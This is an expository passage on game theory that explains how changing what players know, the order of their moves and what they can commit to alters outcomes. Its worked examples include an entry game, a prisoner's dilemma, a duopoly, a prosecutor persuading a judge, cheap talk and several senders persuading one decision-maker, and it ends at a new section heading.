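# Changing the structure of a game: information, order of moves and commitments

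## The base game and the three things a designer can change

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Most of it works out how people will behave in a given situation. A smaller body of work holds the people, their options and their rewards fixed, and examines how behaviour changes when someone alters what the people know, the order in which they move, or what they can bind themselves to do. For example, the chair of a committee can decide whether members vote secretly or aloud, who votes first, and whether members can pledge their votes in advance. The same members may pass a motion under one procedure and reject it under another.

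### Strategies, equilibria and beliefs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. In an example from Osborne (2004), *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a challenger decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent decides whether to acquiesce or fight. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If it enters and the incumbent fights, both get 0.

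A strategy is a full plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to move. The incumbent has one even when the challenger stays out, for instance "fight if the challenger enters". A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the others are doing. If the incumbent plans to fight, the challenger's best response is to stay out and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The entry game has two Nash equilibria, one in which the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces, and another in which the challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. In the second, planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff because it never has to carry out the plan.

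Most people find something wrong with that second equilibrium, because an incumbent facing a new rival would get 1 by acquiescing and 0 by fighting. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes it by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium both in the whole game and in every part of the game that remains after some sequence of moves. Only the equilibrium in which the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces meets this requirement. Osborne adds that, with the same payoffs, an incumbent that could commit beforehand to fighting would keep the challenger out and be better off.

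A player's information matters as much as its ability to make commitments. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines an information set as a group of positions that the player who has to move cannot tell apart. Suppose the incumbent has to order its price cuts before it learns whether the challenger has entered. "Entered" and "stayed out" then lie in one information set, so no subgame begins after entry. Subgame perfection can therefore no longer rule out the threat to fight, and both equilibria survive. The extensive form of a game is the full description of who moves when and what each player knows at that moment.

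Players may also be unsure about a fact that affects payoffs but that none of them controls, such as the size of a market. This fact is called the state. A player who receives a signal about the state uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities. The player multiplies each state's prior probability by the chance of receiving that signal in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In an example of Osborne's, three states have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a player receives the same signal in the first two. After that signal, the player's posterior probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

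### What stays fixed

The base game is the part that a designer cannot change. Oyama (2023), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides, lists its parts as the players, their actions, the possible states with their probabilities, and the payoffs. The information structure, which is separate, is the rule that determines which signal each player receives in each state. The list also leaves out the order in which the players move. Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, calls a similar list, without states, only a partial description, because two situations with the same players, actions and payoffs can differ in who moves first and who sees what.

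Papers differ on whether the order of moves is part of the base game. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, include it and vary only the information. They defend this with the example of the weekly auctions in which central banks lend to commercial banks, where regulations fix the format and it would make no sense to study a different one. They concede that the approach fits the Brexit negotiations badly, because nobody could have written down a fixed sequence of moves for those. Doval and Ely (2020), in *Sequential Information Design*, let both the information and the extensive form vary. A statement about "everything that could happen in this base game" therefore covers more in Doval and Ely's sense than in Makris and Renou's.

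With the order of moves left open, a designer can change three things. The first is information, about other players' moves as well as about the state. In an example from Makris and Renou, player 1 picks one of two actions, and player 2 then picks one of two without seeing player 1's choice. The only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. If the designer shows player 2 the first choice, the game has an equilibrium that gives each player 2, because player 1 can now count on a good reply to a good action.

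A designer can also change the order of moves, or hide from the players where they stand in it.

The third thing a designer can change is the commitments players can make, which theorists studying the other two deliberately rule out. Salcedo lets a mediator change information and timing together but requires that each player still have every original action available when choosing. For example, a prisoner may not first commit to confessing to something and decide later which crime to confess to. Doval and Ely impose a similar restriction, and they also forbid players from delegating a choice to somebody else and require them to know their own action. *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (Doval and Ely, 2020) gives three examples, each of which drops one of these conditions and produces an equilibrium that their main concept cannot reproduce. Letting players commit, even partly,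 therefore makes possible outcomes that changing information and timing alone does not.

In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) group together papers that "take a base game as given" and study how changing its structure affects the outcome. Under information, they list Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) on persuading a single decision-maker, Bergemann and Morris (2016) on several players at once, and Makris and Renou on games with many stages. Under the order of moves, they list Nishihara (1997) and Gallice and Monzón (2019). Salcedo changes both information and the order of moves, as do Doval and Ely. Bizzotto and colleagues change commitments, with a leader who can commit to a set of actions but may not be able to commit to a single one.

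The grouping takes up one paragraph of a literature review, and its papers began from different puzzles, so it is unlikely to amount to a finished common theory. The categories also overlap. If an incumbent chose first, publicly and irreversibly, it would choose to fight and would keep the challenger out, and this change could be classed as one of order or of commitment. Similarly, Bizzotto and colleagues prove that, under a suitable refinement of equilibrium, blurring a follower's view of the leader's action produces exactly the same outcomes as limiting the leader's commitment.

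### A prisoner's dilemma and a duopoly

Two base games make it possible to compare the changes on the same numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to one of them are these (the other's are the mirror image):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | −10 |
| **Defect** | T | 0 |

T, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, is either 8 or 12. When the players choose at the same time, defecting yields T instead of 5 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −10 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 0 when they could have had 5. The gain from defecting against a cooperator is 3 when T is 8 and 7 when T is 12. This difference doesn't change the outcome of the simultaneous game, but it starts to matter once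 the other player can respond to a defection.

Signals about the state are useless here because the payoffs contain no uncertainty. They can help in a variant where the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma depend on an uncertain number θ. This variant appears in *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014), a study of how hard it is to compute good signals.

Players who learn θ exactly cooperate when it is at least 1 and defect otherwise. If they learn only whether θ is above −1, they cooperate whenever it is, because its average over that range is 1, which is just high enough. This partial information works better than either full information or none.

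The second game is a duopoly, a market with two sellers, which comes from Bizzotto and colleagues. Two identical firms each choose a quantity between 0 and 5/3. If their outputs add up to Q, the price is 4 − Q. Making x units costs 3x − 0.4x², so each further unit is a little cheaper than the last. A firm that produces x against a rival's y then earns

x(4 − x − y) − (3x − 0.4x²) = x − xy − 0.6x².

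Setting the derivative with respect to x, 1 − y − 1.2x, equal to zero gives the best response x = 5(1 − y)/6 when y is at most 1. If y is larger, the firm does best to produce nothing. When the firms choose at the same time, each must choose its best response to the other, and the only solution is x = y = 5/11. Each earns 15/121, or about 0.124. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838.

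Here too both players could do better. If each firm held its output to 5/16, each would earn about 0.156. But a firm that expected its rival to do this would raise its own output to about 0.573 and earn 0.197, so the restraint would not last. A prisoner's best action is the same whatever the other prisoner does, while a firm's best output falls by 5/6 of a unit for each extra unit its rival produces. This difference will matter a good deal, because it gives a firm whose output the rival can see some influence over the rival's response.

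### Payments and expectations

An authority with the power to fine could change the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma directly. If T is 8 and the authority fines every defector 4, defecting against a cooperator yields 4, less than the 5 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. This approach belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics in which a designer writes rules that attach outcomes, often including payments, to what people do or report. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, treat the choice of information as a special case of mechanism design in which the designer has no control over outcomes.

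A designer can use the two tools together. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, study a designer who allocates goods among people who value them differently, and who can choose the allocation rule, the information, or both. Separating the tools is still useful for someone who wants to know how much structure can achieve without payments.

A fine of 4 leaves a second equilibrium, in which both players defect. A player who expects the other to defect gets −4 by defecting and −10 by cooperating, so if both expect defection, both defect and pay the fine. Only a fine above 10 removes this equilibrium. Persuading both players to expect cooperation would change the outcome without changing any rule or payoff. This is equilibrium selection rather than a change to the game's structure, but a designer who ignores it can fail.

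### Designers and analysts

Designers and analysts can use the same mathematics. A designer builds a structure to get a result, while an analyst studies what could happen under a structure that somebody else built or that nobody designed. Bergemann and Morris call these the literal and metaphorical readings of information design.

Their example of a firm deciding whether to invest shows how one calculation answers both. Investing pays the firm 0.55 in a good state and −1 in a bad one, the states are equally likely, and staying out pays 0. With no information, the firm expects to lose 0.225 by investing, so it stays out. With full information, it invests half the time. A government that wants investment in both states can raise this probability by recommending investment in every good state and in 55 percent of the bad ones. The firm is then indifferent when it receives the recommendation,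 so it may as well follow it. It invests with probability 0.775, the highest that any information structure can achieve.

The government can aim for an investment rate of 0.775. An analyst who knows the payoffs but not what the firm knows can use the same number as an upper bound, since investment may happen anywhere from never to 77.5 percent of the time. This range is wide because the analyst assumes so little. An analyst who observed a rate of 85 percent over many such firms could conclude that the assumed payoffs or probabilities were wrong, whatever the firms had been told.

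With several players, the possible outcomes are called Bayes correlated equilibria. Salcedo's interdependent-choice equilibrium plays a similar role when the order of moves also varies. Makris and Renou stress that the all-seeing mediator in their version is only a metaphor for describing the set of outcomes. In their example of central bank auctions, the analyst knows the format and the public announcements but not what the banks privately know or tell one another. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) applies the separation in empirical work. The information structures it allows include one in which each player sees only its own payoff shock and another in which no player sees anything.

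A literal designer must commit to a rule for sending signals before the state is known, and follow it even when the truth is inconvenient. Bergemann and Morris admit that this assumption is problematic in many settings. An analyst who only wants bounds does not need to assume that anyone has made such a commitment.

### What a designer settles first

A designer needs an objective, which may differ from the players' own. In the investment example, the government wants the firm to invest even in bad states, when investing loses the firm money. In the duopoly, both firms would gain if both produced less, but their customers would prefer them to produce more. The best structure depends on whom it is meant to benefit, so Bizzotto and colleagues solve the design problem separately for total welfare, for consumers and for producers.

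A designer may not be able to change all three. Regulations may fix an auction's format, for example, and leave only the information open to change. Salcedo grants that control over the timing of people's choices may be a strong assumption, and describes an adaptation in which the mediator controls only the timing of her messages. A designer can control information without knowing the state, just as a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what it will find. But the more the players already know, the less the designer can do, and a government cannot use information to influence a firm that has learned the state for itself. If the players' knowledge is private, the designer may also have to get them to reveal it.

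Controlling who observes what is harder than it looks in the diagrams. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) deals with designers who cannot stop some players from seeing others' supposedly simultaneous moves. Nobody can verify the leak afterwards, so the designer cannot write rules that depend on it. In a Cournot duopoly, a firm that sees its rival's quantity before choosing its own is playing a different game. A designer may also be able to reveal or conceal how the structure came about. *Leadership and cooperation in a sequential prisoner's dilemma* (2025) considers an organisation that can draw the order of moves at random or let one player decide who goes first. If it lets a player decide, it must also choose whether to tell the other player that the order was set this way.

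The last question is which equilibrium the players will play. The usual assumption, which Oyama labels "best-case", is that when a structure has several equilibria, the players settle on the one the designer likes most. This is harmless with a single decision-maker, as Bergemann and Morris point out, but with several players it can determine whether a design works at all. The cautious alternative, adversarial selection, assumes that the players settle on the equilibrium worst for the designer. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva use this assumption in *On Information Design in Games* to compute the best information structure for an investment game. An authority that wanted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and made the same assumption would reject the fine of 4, because in the worst equilibrium under it both players still defect and each is 4 poorer than before.

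## Choosing what a single decision-maker learns

The simplest design problem has one decision-maker and a designer who controls only what that person learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out a method for solving it that much later work uses. The paper calls the designer the sender and the decision-maker the receiver. The sender picks an information structure before anyone knows the state. The receiver knows which structure the sender picked, sees the signal it produces and then acts.

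In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. He chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report everything he finds. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leads her to convict 60 percent of the time, even though she knows how he designed it.

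### From beliefs to a signal

The first step is to write the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's posterior belief. If μ is the probability of guilt that the judge assigns after the signal, the prosecutor's payoff v(μ) is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the sender prefers.

Bayes' rule requires the posterior beliefs that the sender brings about to average to the prior, each weighted by how often it occurs. If some results of the investigation raise the judge's estimate above 0.3, others must lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so the sender can choose any set of posteriors that averages to the prior and then design an investigation that produces it.

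The third step is geometric. If the sender uses two posteriors, his expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two matching points on the graph of v. Let V be the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v. (A concave function never dips below a straight line between two of its points.) The sender's highest possible payoff is the height of V at the prior, and he gains from persuasion exactly when V is above v there.

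For the prosecutor, V(μ) equals 2μ for μ up to 0.5 and 1 above that, so V(0.3) is 0.6. The sloping part of V touches v at 0 and 0.5, so he should produce those two posteriors. They average to 0.3 only if the posterior of 0.5 occurs with probability 0.6 and the posterior of 0 with probability 0.4.

What remains is to recover the signal. The chance of a signal in a given state is the state's posterior probability after that signal, times the overall probability of the signal, divided by the state's prior probability:

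| | If guilty (prior 0.3) | If innocent (prior 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal "guilty"** | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 |
| **Signal "innocent"** | 0 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0 | 1 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7 |

To check this with Bayes' rule, take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 and for 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. A judge who sees the "guilty" signal therefore puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, or 0.5, and convicts. The other 40 defendants are all innocent, and she acquits them.

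The judge is right about 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without any investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information. The same construction gives the bound of 0.775 in the investment example, where the firm invests once the probability of a good state reaches 1/1.55. Dividing the prior of 0.5 by this threshold gives 0.775.

The assumption about ties makes little difference here. If the judge acquitted when indifferent, the prosecutor could have the investigation point to guilt for 42 percent of innocent defendants instead of 3/7 (about 43 percent). When it did, the judge's posterior would be about 0.505, and she would convict 59.4 percent of the time overall. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, show when such an adjustment works in general. With finitely many states and actions, it works if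 every action the receiver might choose is her only best action at some belief, which is true for almost all payoffs.

Kamenica and Gentzkow used geometry that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had applied in the 1960s to games between two players with opposed interests. The players repeat the same game endlessly, but only one of them knows which game it is. Early moves don't affect a player's long-run average payoff, so the informed player's early moves serve only as signals. Aumann and Maschler asked how much of the secret that player should give away, and found the answer by drawing the smallest concave function above the payoff, a step they named concavification.

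### When persuasion helps

The sender does best to reveal everything if v is convex and nothing if v is concave. Suppose a receiver picks a number equal to her probability μ that a project is good, and the prior is 0.3. If the sender's payoff is the square of that number, he gets 0.09 if he reveals nothing and 0.3 on average if he reveals the state. If his payoff is the square root, he gets about 0.55 if he reveals nothing and still averages 0.3 if he reveals the state.

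Most payoff functions, including the prosecutor's step function, are neither concave nor convex. For these, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that persuasion helps if two conditions hold. First, there is some finding that the sender would rather share, if he privately held it, than let the receiver act on the prior. Second, the receiver prefers her default action by a clear margin, so slightly worse news doesn't change what she does. The prosecutor meets both conditions. He would share proof of guilt, and the judge already acquits at 0.3, so evidence of innocence doesn't change her decision. When the receiver has finitely many actions, the second condition holds at almost every prior.

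Two features of the best signal in the prosecutor's case hold more generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right, because the sender could have used any remaining doubt to try to persuade her. When she takes an action the sender likes better while still unsure of the state, she is indifferent between it and another action, because a stronger case than necessary would be wasteful. This second feature can fail for a few special payoffs.

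Drawing v becomes impossible with more than three states. If the sender's payoff depends only on the average state the receiver expects, he can plot it against that single number instead. The plot correctly shows whether persuasion helps, but it can exaggerate by how much. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1, the receiver picks the average she expects, and the sender's payoff is the square of her choice. The lowest concave function on or above the plot equals 1 everywhere, which suggests that the sender can earn 1. But no signal can earn him 1 on average if the state may be 0, because the receiver would always have to be certain that the state is −1 or certain that it is 1, even when it is 0.

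### The commitment objection

The prosecutor's 60 percent conviction rate depends on his sticking to the investigation he announced. Once a test has cleared a defendant, he would rather report that it pointed to guilt. A judge who expected this would ignore the report, keep her estimate of the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit everybody. Most earlier models of communication assumed that senders know the state and can slant their reports. The main objection to Kamenica and Gentzkow's approach is that it assumes full commitment.

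Kamenica and Gentzkow call the assumption strong and defend it with cases where it roughly holds. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and prosecutors who want convictions will disclose the unfavourable evidence anyway. Schools commit to coarse grading policies. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. A soft drink company that runs a public taste test lets customers see the result for themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the sender hide results doesn't change the outcome, provided the receiver knows which test the sender ran and the sender can't falsify what he reports.

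These defences are convincing where outsiders can inspect the procedure. They are weaker for a private adviser, and even for the prosecutor they hold only if he controls all the evidence. If a surprise witness came forward, the prosecutor would have to report something he had planned never to learn. When the sender can't commit, the calculation still gives an upper bound on his gain, because he can't do better with any other form of communication than with full commitment.

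### What weaker commitment costs

Without commitment, the sender's messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect anyone's payoff and don't bind anyone. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study this case in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* for senders who, like the prosecutor, care only about what the receiver does. Every message such a sender uses must give him the same payoff, or he would always send the better one. He can therefore join points on the graph of v only with flat lines, whereas full commitment also allows sloping ones. His best payoff is the value at the prior of the smallest quasiconcave function that is nowhere below v. A function is quasiconcave if, between any two points, it never falls below the lower of its values at those points. The prosecutor's step function is already quasiconcave, so his best payoff is v(0.3), which is 0.

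Cheap talk can be valuable. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, with equal probability. She passes a reform if she is more than 75 percent sure that it is the good one, and is indifferent at 75 percent. A think tank gets 1 from reform 1, 2 from reform 2 and 0 from nothing. It recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one, and a third of the time when it isn't. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is then 75 percent sure, and she passes it only half the time. The think tank expects 1 from either recommendation, so it gains nothing by switching between them. With full commitment, it could use the same recommendations and earn 5/3, because the lawmaker could then pass reform 2 every time it was recommended instead of half the time.

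With finitely many states and actions, Lipnowski and Ravid prove that at almost every prior, either cheap talk already gives the sender his best possible payoff or commitment would strictly help him. Their analysis assumes the sender doesn't care about the state at all, which is exactly true of few real senders. For two states, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that the best cheap-talk payoff survives if the sender cares slightly about the state, although some of the equilibria do not.

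Many senders can commit only partly. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022), Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin suppose that an institution issues the report as announced with probability χ, and that otherwise the sender secretly chooses the message. The receiver can't tell whether the sender interfered. To find the sender's best payoff, they separate the messages he would send when he interferes from those that only an honest report would contain. They cap v at the value of the messages he picks himself before concavifying it, because no honest message can be worth more to him than those.

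When the prosecutor interferes, he always has the laboratory report guilt, so even with a perfect official test, innocent defendants receive a "guilty" report with probability 1 − χ. The judge convicts on that report only if at least half of the defendants who receive it are guilty, which requires 0.7(1 − χ) ≤ 0.3, or χ ≥ 4/7. Above this level, interference does not reduce the prosecutor's conviction rate, because he can offset it by ordering a stricter test. If χ is 0.8, the official test should point to guilt for 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, and interference supplies the rest. Just below 4/7, his conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero.

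Lipnowski and colleagues find that drops of this kind are common. In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75 percent sure that it is bad, and 1 otherwise. Average investment is 1.5 when credibility χ is at least 3/4, falls gradually to 4/3 as χ falls to 2/3, and drops to 1 just below that. Such drops rarely happen at full credibility, though, so a small doubt about a sender's commitment seldom overturns the standard solution.

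The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when the bank's credibility, χ, falls from 1 to 2/3, because a less credible bank has to order a more revealing report to be believed. The judge doesn't benefit in this way when the prosecutor is less credible. The prosecutor's unfavourable message already proves innocence, so distrust can't make him reveal more.

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider a different weakness. The receiver can't see how the sender assigns messages, but she can see how often he uses each one, as when a university publishes the distribution of its grades. The sender can then cheat only by swapping. A prosecutor whose laboratory should report guilt in 60 percent of cases could clear a guilty defendant and incriminate an innocent one in his place. He gets 1 for any conviction, so he gains nothing from the swap, and the judge can go on trusting the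 reports. Publishing the totals does as much for him as full commitment. The same holds for every sender who cares only about the receiver's action:

| What the receiver can rely on | Prosecutor's best conviction rate | Leader's best average investment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cheap talk) | 0 | 1 |
| The announced rule, with probability χ | 0.6 if χ is at least 4/7, otherwise 0 | 1.5 if χ is at least 3/4; 2χ from 2/3 to 3/4; otherwise 1 |
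| The overall distribution of messages | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The announced rule, always | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The prosecutor is honest here only because he is indifferent about whom the judge convicts. Lin and Liu give two examples in which the party providing the information is not indifferent. In the first, 30 percent of a used-car dealer's cars are good, and buyers will buy a car only if they are at least 50 percent sure it is good. The dealer gets 2 for any sale, 1 for keeping a good car and 0 for keeping a bad one. With full commitment, he would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, and earn 1.2 per car. But if buyers see only that 60 percent of cars pass, he could pass only bad cars, keep the good ones and earn 1.5 if buyers still bought the cars that passed. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing, which leaves him with 0.3. In the second example, a school that places students with employers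 has the opposite incentive. It gets 2 when an employer hires a strong student and 1 when an employer hires a weak one. Swapping a strong student's grade with a weak student's would therefore reduce its payoff by 1, so employers can believe its grades.

The general test is whether the sender could gain by any chain of swaps that leaves the totals unchanged. When the receiver has two actions, and a better state makes the higher action more attractive to both sides, the sender loses nothing by publishing the totals. With more actions, this agreement may not be enough. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, both sides agree in this way but the sender can't gain at all, because the signal he needs would leave the receiver unsure after two different messages, which would give the sender something to swap.

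Recent work gives a quicker way to tell whether commitment matters. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, consider a sender who cares only about the receiver's action. They show that, for almost all payoffs such a sender could have, commitment is valuable exactly when a committed sender would want to randomise. The prosecutor would, since he treats identical innocent defendants differently. Without randomness, he could get convictions in at most 30 percent of cases. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) adds that when such a sender can't commit, cheap talk is efficient only if it gets him his favourite action for certain. Otherwise, some other pattern of actions would help one side without hurting the other. The prosecutor's silence is inefficient because both he and the judge would prefer convicting only the guilty to acquitting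 everyone.

A sender who will face many receivers may be able to build credibility through his record. Publishing every past message along with the truth works less well than one would expect. When an innocent defendant receives a "guilty" report, the public can't tell whether the prosecutor cheated or the announced rule happened to produce that report, so it must sometimes punish a prosecutor who did nothing wrong. *Persuasion for the long run* shows that coarse summary statistics, like the ratings on many websites, can avoid this problem and support the full persuasion outcome. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) studies another check, in which senders' verifiable claims must prove truthful once the state is known, and treats this requirement as one more constraint on the posteriors they can produce.

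### Several senders

Judges usually hear from more than one side. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) uses the example of a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which each side hired an economist. The two economists analysed the same data with different statistical models, reached opposite conclusions and took turns rebutting each other. In Li and Norman's model, every sender can run any test on the same unknown state and sees which tests earlier senders chose. The decision-maker sees all the results.

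The model can be solved backwards, by looking for beliefs that no remaining sender wants to refine. If a sender leaves the decision-maker with any other belief, a later sender will add information. The first sender may as well induce beliefs that no later sender will refine, and there is always an equilibrium in which only the first sender reveals anything.

The order in which senders speak can greatly affect how much the decision-maker learns. In one of their examples there are two states, and the decision-maker begins with a probability of, say, 0.8 on one of them. Sender A alone would move her to a posterior of either 0.5 or 1. If sender B speaks after A, A produces posteriors of 2/3 and 1 instead, so she learns less than she would from A alone. If B speaks first, she learns everything, because A would exploit any remaining doubt in the way that is worst for B, and B therefore prefers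 to leave none. A would do better if it could promise to add no information at a posterior of 2/3, but a sender who speaks last can't make that promise.

Adding a sender at the end can therefore reduce what the decision-maker learns, but adding one at the beginning can't, as long as the payoffs contain no exact ties, and with two states it leaves her at least as well informed as before. When senders speak several times, only each sender's last turn affects which beliefs survive, although an extra turn at the very start can help the sender who gets it. Li and Norman don't conclude that rebuttals are pointless, because their senders can convey any amount of information in one turn, while real arguments are limited in length and complexity.

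Li and Norman find that having senders speak together is never less informative than having them speak in turn. With two states it is always at least as informative, but with more states the two may be impossible to rank. When senders choose at the same time, the decision-maker can end with a belief only if no sender wants to refine it in any way. When they take turns, a sender may hold back a refinement because a later sender's response would remove its benefit, so the decision-maker can be left with more doubt. The result requires that payoffs contain no exact ties, that senders who choose together do not randomise over their tests, and that each can correlate a test with the others'. If senders who speak together must run independent tests, speaking in turn can be more informative.

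The decision-maker learns the truth, whatever the order or timing of the senders' moves, if at each belief where she is on the border between actions, at least one sender would rather she knew it. The prosecutor's case meets this condition once a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal can also run tests. The judge is on the border only when she thinks the probability of guilt is 0.5. If she would convict at that belief, the defence lawyer would rather she knew the truth, and if she would acquit, the prosecutor would. With both lawyers able to run tests, the judge is always right, and the conviction rate falls from 60 to 30 percent.

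Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022) reach a different ranking in *Long information design* because their two designers, who have opposed interests, each control an independent piece of information. The designers can keep disclosing for as long as either wants to. In the main application, two sellers demonstrate their products to a buyer who will choose the one with the higher expected value.

Suppose each product either suits the buyer and is worth 1 to her, or doesn't and is worth 0. Product A suits her with probability 0.5 and product B with probability 0.2. If A's seller goes first and B's last, A's seller says nothing. B's seller then runs a demonstration that brings B's expected value either just above 0.5 or down to 0, and the buyer expects about 0.5, as if she had learned nothing. If B's seller goes first, A's seller can respond to whatever the demonstration shows. A demonstration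 that sometimes raised B's expected value to 0.8, and otherwise lowered it to 0, would win B the sale about 9 percent of the time. One that reveals everything wins it 10 percent of the time, the most B can get, so B's seller chooses that. When B turns out to suit the buyer, A's seller has to reveal everything in reply. Overall, the buyer expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, as much as full information would give her.

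Koessler and colleagues show that letting the sellers answer each other without a deadline is worse for the buyer than the better of these two orders. In the open-ended version, only one seller discloses anything, and the buyer is exactly as well off as she would be with no information. A seller who tries to pull clearly ahead risks a bad result, after which the rival can take the sale without revealing anything. The best format for the buyer gives each seller one turn, with the seller whose product looks better beforehand going last.

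Li and Norman's ranking fails here because neither seller can reveal what the other is hiding. If both sellers could freely disclose the same facts, the buyer would learn everything and the format would make no difference. Anyone organising such a hearing should therefore first find out what each seller can test.

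## Choosing what several players learn

In the examples so far, several people might supply information, but only one person acted on it. When two or more people act, each has to predict what the others will do, which depends on the signals they received. To show what this changes, Bergemann and Morris add a second firm to their investment example. As before, investing pays 0.55 in a good state and −1 in a bad one, the states are equally likely, and staying out pays 0. Each firm now also gets an extra payoff ε if both invest. A positive ε could describe firms whose products sell better together, and a negative one firms that compete for the same customers.

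A firm that receives an encouraging report now wants to know whether its rival received one too. The rival's investment makes the firm's own investment more attractive if ε is positive and less attractive if ε is negative. The rival reasons in the same way, so each firm also cares what its rival believes about the report the firm received. The designer therefore has to decide how the two firms' reports are correlated, as well as how accurate each one is.

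### Recommendations that players will follow

Let ν(a, θ) be the probability that the state is θ and the players take the combination of actions a. The designer can't change how likely the states are, so for each state θ the probabilities ν(a, θ) must add up to the prior probability of θ. The players must also be willing to take these actions. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions according to ν and privately tells each player only that player's part of it. A player i who hears "take aᵢ" compares aᵢ with every alternative bᵢ, and is willing to obey if

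Σ ν(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ is the player's payoff, a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions, and the sum runs over all their possible actions and all states. This is the obedience constraint, and there is one for every player, every action the mediator might recommend and every alternative to that action. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a distribution ν that matches the prior and satisfies all these constraints.

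The sum equals the player's expected gain from obeying, multiplied by the probability of hearing that recommendation. Bayes' rule would divide by this probability, but dividing by a positive number doesn't change whether the sum is at least 0. Omitting the division makes the constraint linear in ν, which later makes the designer's problem easy to solve.

Real information structures contain test results, forecasts and rumours as well as recommendations, but a designer can achieve just as much with recommendations alone, as Oyama shows in a short proof. Suppose a firm can receive the reports "excellent", "fair" and "poor", and invests after the first two. If the designer replaces those two with the single message "invest", investing is still at least as good on average as staying out, because it was at least as good after each report. The firm behaves as before, so its rival has no reason to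 change either. Conversely, any distribution that satisfies the obedience constraints defines an information structure in which the signals are the recommendations and everyone obeys.

Splitting a message is riskier than merging two. A firm that invests when told to "invest" might stay out if it learned that the underlying report was only "fair". So, as Bergemann and Morris point out, a designer never gains by giving players more information than they will use.

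The general theorem allows for players who already know something. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) start with a given information structure and let the players receive any further signals. They prove that the outcomes that can then arise in equilibrium are exactly the Bayes correlated equilibria. The obedience constraints must hold separately for each thing a player might already know. The result assumes that a single designer can choose any information structure, that players can use information at no cost, and that they settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers.

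If there is only one possible state, a Bayes correlated equilibrium is the same as a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Signals can still help players coordinate. A traffic light gives drivers no information about the road, but a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop.

### When firms should see the same signal

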